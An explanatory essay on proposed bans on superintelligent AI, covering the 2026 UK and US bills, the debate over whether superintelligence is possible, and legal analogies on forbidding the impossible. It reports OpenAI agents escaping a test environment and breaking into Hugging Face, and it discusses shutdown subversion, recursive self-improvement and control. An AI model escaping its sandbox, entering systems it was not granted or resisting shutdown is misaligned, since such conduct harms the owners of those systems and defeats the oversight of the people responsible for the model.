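# Can a ban on building advanced AI work when people dispute that it can be built?

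## What would the proposed bans forbid, and who wants them?

A ban on superintelligence would be a law or treaty that forbids building an AI system better than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has demonstrated such a system. Legislators introduced bills against it in the UK Parliament and the US Congress in September 2026, and tens of thousands of people, including some of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, have signed a call for a prohibition. Neither government supports a ban. People disagree about the danger and about whether superintelligence can be built, but a person's view on whether it can be built doesn't reliably predict whether they want a ban.

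### The vocabulary

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model that Amazon unveiled on 1 December 2026 has 1.1 trillion of them, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. Developers run the network over huge quantities of text, code and images, and after each batch they adjust the parameters so that its predictions improve slightly. After this first stage, called pretraining, they run further rounds that reward the system for following instructions and finishing tasks.

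All of this takes computing work, or compute, which people in the field count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The US bill sets one of its thresholds at 10²⁵ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second nonstop would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days. Compute appeals to lawmakers because an inspector can count it before anyone knows what the trained system will be able to do.

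Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, so claims to have reached it are hard to settle: Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* has Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggesting that his company's model Astra, released on 3 September 2026, could be powerful enough to qualify. Superintelligence is a step beyond that, AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. (The bills define it in other ways.)

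Automated AI research means using AI to improve AI. When each system helps build its successor, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think it will be reached this way. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in November that companies were already using AI to build their next models. In the passages quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute also said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involved.

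A ban forbids development permanently or until stated conditions are met. A moratorium, or pause, halts it temporarily. Ordinary regulation lets development continue but imposes duties such as safety tests, licences, incident reports and liability for harm. These categories can overlap. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a House of Commons select committee has asked for a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and prohibit the deployment of particular systems. This would be regulation that allows for a moratorium, and it would not outlaw superintelligence as such.

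### From a six-month pause to two bills

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Unlike the proposed bans, the letter asked for a halt of stated length to something everybody agreed was coming, the next model.

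The Future of Life Institute's next big petition, in October 2025, proposed a ban with a different target, superintelligence, and no fixed end date. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 70,000 people have signed, some of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The organisers clearly sought an unusual mix of signatories, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry.

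Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, insisted that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description is reasonable for the first condition, which resembles the proof of safety that regulators ask of a new drug. But "prohibition", the signatories' own word, seems right because of the second condition, under which a developer who satisfied every scientist could still have to wait for the public.

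The institute released a national US poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent favoured the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, summarised this as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people who were undecided or wanted some rules. The 64 per cent is the relevant figure for a ban, and it comes from a poll that the campaign itself published.

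Legislation followed in September 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had repeatedly got out of control that summer. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. He told the Commons that a superintelligent system would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, had drafted the bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls it a first step toward an international agreement. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. It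 would also allow the government to monitor and restrict precursors, meaning the resources, skills and research results that bring superintelligence closer and often have other uses. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that offenders would face large fines or prison, and that ministers would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

The American bill is broader and a good deal harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It combines two measures that press reports often run together:

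- A permanent ban on superintelligence. This reaches beyond systems that surpass human intelligence to those with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", in the words of Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Casar added that it covers "AI building AI", in other words recursive self-improvement.
- A temporary pause on advanced AI. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains.

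People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose the federal charter that the bill would require them to hold, and could have to hand over their technology to be destroyed. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* notes that Sanders modelled these penalties on the laws against building nuclear weapons illegally.

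"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters. That is roughly true of the pause as The Standard describes it, since systems already released could stay in use, though their makers could not improve them. Critics say the real threat to existing products is the permanent ban. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits the bill would outlaw. Whether that is fair depends on the definitions, but the dispute over this bill is about existing systems as well as hypothetical ones.

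A researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer have endorsed the American bill, which would restrain both companies. The engineer said he was not speaking for his employer and called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported both endorsements and judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to committee. Sanders was still pressing the case on 2 December, when he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause, regulation and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes that Democrats won both chambers in the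 November midterms. If that is right, they will run the committees from January. But the present bills lapse with the old Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could still veto whatever passed.

### Slower, or stopped

On 12 September, between the announcement of the American bill and its unveiling, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to slow the advance of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. This would delay advanced AI without forbidding it, though headlines made it sound as if the industry had joined the campaign for a ban.

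On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) in research on its successors. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Phillips reported that on the same day Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Their proposal would allow superintelligence but limit how far ahead of people it gets, whereas Sobel's bill would forbid anyone to build it.

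Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that it made no difference whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, since neither was "remotely acceptable". But rather than a ban, he asked for common standards for measuring risk, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments. Sanders argues that slowing down is not enough. When you are racing towards a cliff, he says in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal".

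Campaigners have become more flexible about how to reach their goals. That same week, Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, put a list of demands to governments in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He asked mostly for ordinary regulation, including licensing, liability for companies and their executives, and exclusion from markets for firms that break the rules. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

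### Where governments stand

Downing Street refused to back the UK bill on the day Sobel presented it, saying that a ban was not the "right approach" but that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to reconsider and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons provisionally scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support, and MPs mostly use them to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers.

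The government's view of the summer's incidents helps to explain the refusal. Sanders and Sobel treat the incidents as early signs of machines that nobody can control. The day before Sobel's speech, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that all of the incidents had arisen in testing or development environments. He said that existing best practice in security, with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented them. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, also accepted that AI capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them, and that this could pose a significant risk to public safety. He proposed better defences and more testing in response.

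Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the campaigners in tone. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point", and that the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, built on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The programme in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not include a ban.

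Donald Trump wants no international rules. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September he compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he calls a hoax, and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". His administration has also ruled out mandatory licensing of new models at home. Later that week, Reuters reported, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but this obliges neither side to stop anything. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who responded to Amodei's September essay by complaining about "fearmongering". There is more support for limits elsewhere. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and a group of Canadian legislators has backed a ControlAI campaign for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

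### The puzzle

The British government does not want to forbid superintelligent AI. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how it planned to regulate the technology. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that there was still debate about the definition of superintelligent AI and about "whether it is achievable", and later declined to speculate about legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Eight days after that exchange, another minister told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

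People who expect AI to become very powerful disagree about how dangerous it is. Amodei and Altman run companies that are trying to build extremely capable AI, but they take the danger seriously and ask for a limit on how fast it is developed. Trump also expects enormous things of the technology but dismisses the danger. Axios briefly mentions critics who see the talk of doom as a kind of advertising for the AI industry and a distraction from the harm that existing products already do.

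This last group is puzzling, because many of the people who doubt that superintelligence will exist any time soon are firmly against banning it. If superintelligence is a fantasy, or a century away, a ban would forbid nothing that anyone alive could do, so a sceptic might be expected to be indifferent to it or even to sign the petition.

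## What exactly is disputed about whether superintelligence is possible?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a ban on superintelligence but expects AI very like superintelligence by about 2030. In a 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he imagined an AI system that had largely solved mathematics, was speeding up other sciences, including AI research, and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by the end of the decade "without posing the kinds of risks that Max is worried about".

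So there is nothing puzzling about Ball's opposition: he thinks a ban would forbid something real and useful. Other opponents think there is nothing to forbid. At least five claims get run together when people argue about whether superintelligence is "possible":

- A machine could, as a matter of physics, outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.
- Present methods, chiefly the training of large neural networks on data, can produce such a machine.
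- It could arrive within the years that a ban would be in force.
- Greater intelligence would give the machine, or whoever owned it, decisive power over everyone else.
- Nobody could reliably control it.

A ban makes sense only if superintelligence might be physically possible. It doesn't depend on whether present methods can produce superintelligence, unless its drafters write the law around those methods, as the American bill partly does with its compute threshold. A ban on superintelligence itself, however it is built, would also cover a technique invented in 2040. Timing affects how urgent the ban is and how long it has to last.

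The case for a ban rests on claims about how powerful a superintelligence would be and whether it could be controlled, and power matters more. In the House of Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Strasburger worried that a small group could use such a system to concentrate economic and political power and leave most people with none (Hansard, 2026). That could happen even if the system obeyed its owner perfectly. A system that ignored its owner but could do very little would be a faulty product, which existing law already covers. On control, signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* need only deny that scientists agree superintelligence can be controlled, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody could ever control it.

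### Could any machine do it?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think no machine will ever match human intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends an argument they first made in a book. Both are materialists, so the argument doesn't depend on a soul or anything else non-physical. A computer can only execute algorithms, they say, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in constant exchange with its natural and social world. Such a system evolves, depends on context and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model it only in part and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program will reproduce such a system's behaviour, however fast the hardware.

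The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one instance for long enough gives the same average as looking across many instances. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, a £1 stake is worth about £131 on average, while the typical player has about half a penny.

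Machine learning developers use a system's average error on past examples to estimate its error on future ones. The estimate is sound only if the future examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. Human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so on this argument excellent results in training guarantee nothing about performance in the world.

This argument shows at most that such methods "guarantee nothing." They can still be right most of the time, and people don't have a guarantee either. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher replying to the book, made a similar point. He argued that Landgrebe and Smith had shown that perfectly emulating the human nervous system is impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not that it is logically impossible, and that a machine may not need perfection anyway. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning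 Manage Complexity?*, offers a reason why imperfect models can work well. The processes that generate training data are often more complex than anything a model could compute exactly, and the model handles this by using probabilities.

Defenders of machine intelligence sometimes appeal to physics instead. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their environment, which nobody can measure. That is a good objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but it does little to rule out a machine that gets better results than people by some other route. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond adequately to situations for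 which nothing prepared them. If so, ordinary matter can do this, and the ability evolved without a mathematical model.

The physical possibility of superintelligence therefore has not been ruled out, and Ball explicitly concedes it. This claim matters least to most working sceptics, who would mostly say that many possible things never get built.

### Can learning from data get there?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a kind of computation, but deny that anyone can produce something like it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "Flying pigs are also possible in principle" before giving what they present as a mathematical proof of their claim.

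Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many samples as she likes of human beings behaving in situations, with no errors in the data, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

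Here A(s) is what her program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things a person might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show 10 of them, a behaviour picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being one of the 10. Her program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), where n measures the complexity of the situation. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. She only needs to succeed with some non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that her task is still intractable, meaning that any method that works on tiny cases will need an astronomical amount of time or data on situations of real human complexity.

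The proof is by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists can show to be intractable under standard assumptions. Someone has a source of paired inputs and yes-or-no outputs, and is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could run it on samples from the source and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would exist; if repeated attempts all failed, it almost certainly wouldn't. Her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so under those assumptions she can't have such a method.

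Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations.

The flaw is in the step that replaces human behaviour with the mystery source. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses the letter D informally for the distribution of what people do in situations, but formally for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The formal definition includes sources nobody could learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recovery. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

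Guerzhoy shows how large the gap is by replacing "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics still works, so it would follow that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, which a neural network disproved in 2012. A similar substitution would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. These tasks can be learned because photographs have regularities, and engineers build networks with a bias towards finding them. Human behaviour is full of regularities too. For example, anyone modelling chess moves can begin from the rules of chess. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has proved whether these regularities are enough to make human behaviour learnable. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that complexity theory is of no practical use for understanding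 the limits of AI, since its results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit.

Guerzhoy's objection looks sound, and the proof has another weakness as an argument against a ban. It concerns programs that behave like people, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people. As Lord Tarassenko pointed out in the House of Lords, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does its one job better than any human. It does this without working the way a biochemist would.

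In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues from evolution that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures capable of human language, then our existence was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. This counts against the view that no process could tractably produce intelligence. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, whereas evolution had no such samples and had billions of years.

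Most well-known doubts about language models are less ambitious. Guerzhoy sorted them by the kind of limit involved and found that a surprising number concern learnability. On this view, a computer could do a task in principle and a network could represent it, but a language model won't learn it from a feasible amount of data. He puts Yann LeCun's argument in this group. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the research behind modern neural networks, holds that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system work out the consequences of an action before taking it. He thinks language alone won't supply one, because language is a small part of intelligence and the physical world is messy. Tarassenko, summarising the range of expert opinion for the Lords, put Hinton at one end and LeCun, who thinks superintelligence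 is a long way off and won't be built on language models, at the other.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the industry, starts from reliability. Language models make things up and fail on problems a little way outside their training, and he argues that more of the same training won't cure this, because the systems lack the explicit rules and symbols that would let them reason dependably. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim that the networks can't represent what is needed, together with a claim of intractability. That is a stronger position than LeCun's, and harder to defend, since theorems from around 1990 show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. (They don't show that training will ever find the right settings, as Landgrebe and Smith rightly add.)

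Many researchers share LeCun's and Marcus's doubts. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question was only about scaling, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2030 could have given the same answer as someone who expected it never. LeCun himself has spent years working on the alternative he thinks will succeed. Doubts about current methods are a strong objection to a law that covers only today's language models, but hardly an objection to one that bans AGI however it is built.

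### How soon could it come?

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soonest usually assume that automated AI research will speed up with each generation of systems. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the extreme version of this assumption in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), arguing that there is no good reason to expect self-improving machines to quickly reach many times human intelligence.

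He gave several reasons. Good ideas get harder to find. The chip industry, for example, now needs about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of transistors as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth, such as running experiments or building data centres, took as long as ever, research would go only ten times faster. And in several fields, such as computer chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement.

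People who expect rapid acceleration can accept that ideas get harder to find. They reply that the supply of researchers will grow too, because anyone can run as many copies of an AI system as the available chips allow. Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If the improved systems supply four times as much effort, the next doubling takes half as long, and progress accelerates. If they supply only one and a half times as much, it takes a third longer, and progress slows down even though machines are doing the research. The disagreement is therefore about how fast research gets harder and how fast AI adds to research effort, and nobody has measured either rate well.

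Thorstad's argument is a reason to think sudden superintelligence is less likely. It does not count against the possibility that ordinary progress produces superintelligence in twenty or thirty years, when a ban with no end date would still be in force.

Experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary greatly with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of published AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The group also asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answer was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view. At the time of Ball's debate with Tegmark, forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected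 the first general AI system by 2033. Tegmark, a leading campaigner for a ban, thought it highly unlikely that anyone would develop superintelligence in 2025.

Test scores are the other kind of evidence, and Landgrebe and Smith devote half their essay to attacking them. Their strongest example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems had scored about 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its scores on the test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and answers were public and had entered the training data. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a harder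 test, released in 2025, that drew partly on private code.

This is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the models' abilities. Recalling solutions from memory raises a model's score, but many of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers scores. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the fall to 23 per cent came from longer and harder tasks. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent leaks, and that bad benchmarks are no evidence that AGI is impossible.

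Rising test scores weaken any prediction that language models are about to stall, but they don't answer the deeper objections. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a fixed test can never show that a system will cope when the world changes, because the test is a sample from a fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every success counts as a failure of testing, no result can refute the position, so the failures don't add much support to it either. Landgrebe and Smith do make one prediction that could turn out to be wrong, which is that tests built from constantly renewed material, kept out of training and resistant to gaming, will show that machines can't cope with what they haven't seen before.

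### Would it be powerful, and could anyone control it?

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate about machine intelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but are vastly more powerful because of technology. In their view, AI is more technology and will add to what people and institutions can do. How much power an AI system has depends largely on what its users connect it to and allow it to decide. Businesses and hospitals change their habits slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to spread over decades. They would control AI with methods that already work for other complicated systems, such as audits, monitoring and limiting each program to the access its job requires.

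Their argument is a serious challenge to a ban because it would still hold if machines outscored everybody on every test. Its weak point is the assumption that people will be slow to give AI access to real accounts and computers. An AI agent is worth paying for because it can use these by itself, and a company that withholds access gets less out of it than a competitor that doesn't.

Tegmark told Ball that most scientists who work on the question agree that nobody currently has a clue how to control something vastly smarter than people. He compared such a system to a new species more capable than humans in every way. Ball replied that he had not yet seen a persuasive account of the mechanism that would cause extinction. He also doubted that OpenAI, Anthropic or their competitors would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government.

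Some theorists have tried to prove that controlling advanced AI is impossible. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys such work, including results on whether people could contain or predict an advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can accurately predict all the actions of an agent smarter than themselves. But people can manage what they can't predict. They can switch off a chess program that beats them, even though they can't foresee its every move. The proofs about containment generally show that no procedure could vet every possible program. Concluding that a particular program can't be vetted repeats the mistake in the proof about Dr Ingenia, which also moved from all cases to a single case. An engineer needs assurance only about her own system, which she can design to be easier to check, though nobody has produced that assurance so far. A sceptic who accepts Guerzhoy's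 objection to the proof that AGI is out of reach should find a proof that control is impossible equally unconvincing.

The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to each side. Nobody had granted OpenAI's agents access to that company's systems, so an AI system's power isn't limited to what people choose to give it. The agents were also still in testing, so a dangerous model can do harm even if Ball is right that companies wouldn't release one. On the other side, the British AI minister concluded that good security practice would almost certainly have prevented the break-in, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. Most people would say the agents were far from superintelligent, and nothing they did came close to decisive power. The incident shows that a leading AI company can lose control of its current systems, but not whether good security would hold against much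 more capable ones.

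## Does it make sense to forbid what may be impossible?

An opponent of a ban doesn't have to take a side on whether superintelligence is possible. There is an argument that a ban would be a mistake either way:

1. Either somebody could build superintelligence while the ban was in force, or nobody could.
2. If nobody could, the ban would forbid nothing that anyone was able to do, so it would be pointless.
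3. If somebody could, somebody would do it anyway, so the ban would fail.
4. The ban would therefore be either pointless or a failure.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a supporter of the ban has to find something wrong with premise 2 or premise 3.

### If nobody can build it

One reply to premise 2 is that a pointless ban would do little harm. This argument came up when the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in October 2025. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism of the statement, which Krishnan called a "Stop AI" letter. Yet according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Krishnan had also said that he didn't expect even AGI any time soon. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and had signed the statement, argued that if the critics were right about timing, any reasonable version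 of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years, because it would stop only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence.

That works for the ban Mowshowitz had in mind, which would apply only to projects that were getting close to superintelligence. But there is no agreed way to measure closeness, so the bills also restrict precursors. The American bill, for example, would pause large training runs however far the result was from superintelligence. Training runs of that size also produce systems that people use for programming and office work, and those would be worth having even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

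Ball was worried about this kind of drawback. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence, though Mowshowitz doubted it. Ball objected to keeping the ban in place until the work was proven safe, because he didn't see how existing research could carry on under that rule. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball's position makes sense, because somebody would have to judge whether the work was safe, and that body would probably want to inspect a great deal of research that was nowhere near superintelligence.

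In January 1404, Henry IV of England signed the Act Against Multipliers, which made it a felony to "multiply" gold or silver, meaning to turn base metals into precious ones. *Alchemy and The Act Against Multipliers* (Koladis, 2023) explains that he feared alchemists would use their gold to counterfeit coins and weaken the crown. No alchemist knew how to make gold or silver from other metals, so the act ought to have done no harm.

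Parliament repealed the ban in 1688, by the calendar then in use, and gave its reasons in *An Act to Repeale the Statute made in the fifth yeare*, which British History Online reproduces. People had become highly skilled at melting and refining metals and at extracting gold and silver from English ores, but fear of the old statute led them to work abroad, "to the great Losse and Detriment of this Realme". A refiner and a successful alchemist would both have ended up with more gold than they seemed to start with, and the statute's wording didn't clearly distinguish between them.

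Parliament may have exaggerated the loss. The chemist Robert Boyle had lobbied for the repeal, and supporters of a new law use its preamble to make their best case. Still, the loss the preamble describes fell on ordinary metalworking, which had nothing to do with what worried the king. Parliament also found a narrower way to protect the coinage by requiring refiners to take all the gold and silver they extracted to the Mint at the Tower of London, which would pay them full value.

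So premise 2 understates the harm a ban can do. Banning something impossible can still do real damage, and how much depends on what else the ban stops.

### Punishing the attempt

English law can punish people for attempting the impossible. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, anyone who intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it is guilty of an attempt, even if the facts make the offence impossible. Criminal lawyers have argued about whether it makes sense to forbid what can't be done since at least the 1860s, when an English judge wondered about a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, believing it belongs to someone else and meaning to steal it.

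The leading case involved a man called Shivpuri, who agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of drugs from India and pass on the packages inside. Officers arrested him outside Southall station in November 1982 with one of the packages in his bag. He confessed and said he had believed the package contained heroin or cannabis. Scientists analysed the powder and found that it was snuff or something similarly harmless.

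In *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld Shivpuri's convictions. To do so, it had to overrule its own decision from a year earlier, which had cleared a woman who bought a video recorder mistakenly believing it was stolen. Lord Bridge, who had written one of the two main opinions in her favour, now said that decision was wrong. He had reasoned that her purchase was "objectively innocent", but every failed attempt is innocent if the court ignores what the person meant to do. A man who stabs a bolster believing it is his enemy has only damaged some bedding, but the law treats him as an attempted murderer because he meant to kill.

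The Model Penal Code, a template many American states have drawn on, takes much the same position. Its drafters wanted courts to look at "the actor's disposition", the legal commentary *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains, because people who try to commit a crime have shown that they are dangerous. For most offences, the code grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime. There may be a defence for people who use hopeless methods, such as a "voodoo doctor" who tries to kill with a curse. According to *§ 27.07 Defense*, it applies where a reasonable person would think the method completely inappropriate to the aim. The defence mostly exists in scholarly articles and judges' passing remarks, and only one state has put it into a statute.

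A law could therefore punish people for trying to build superintelligence without deciding whether they would succeed. A company trying to build it falls somewhere between Shivpuri and the voodoo doctor. Shivpuri was wrong about his powder, but heroin exists, and he might have carried the real thing next time. If superintelligence can't exist, no company will build it next time either, so there is much less reason to treat the attempt as dangerous. But nobody knows that it can't exist, and a court could hardly call the attempt hopeless when scientists like Hinton think superintelligence might be close.

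The law of attempts is still a poor model for a ban because it depends on intention, which companies can hide. The *Statement on Superintelligence* notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence. If that goal were the main element of a crime, they would presumably stop stating it and describe the same training runs as work on a better assistant.

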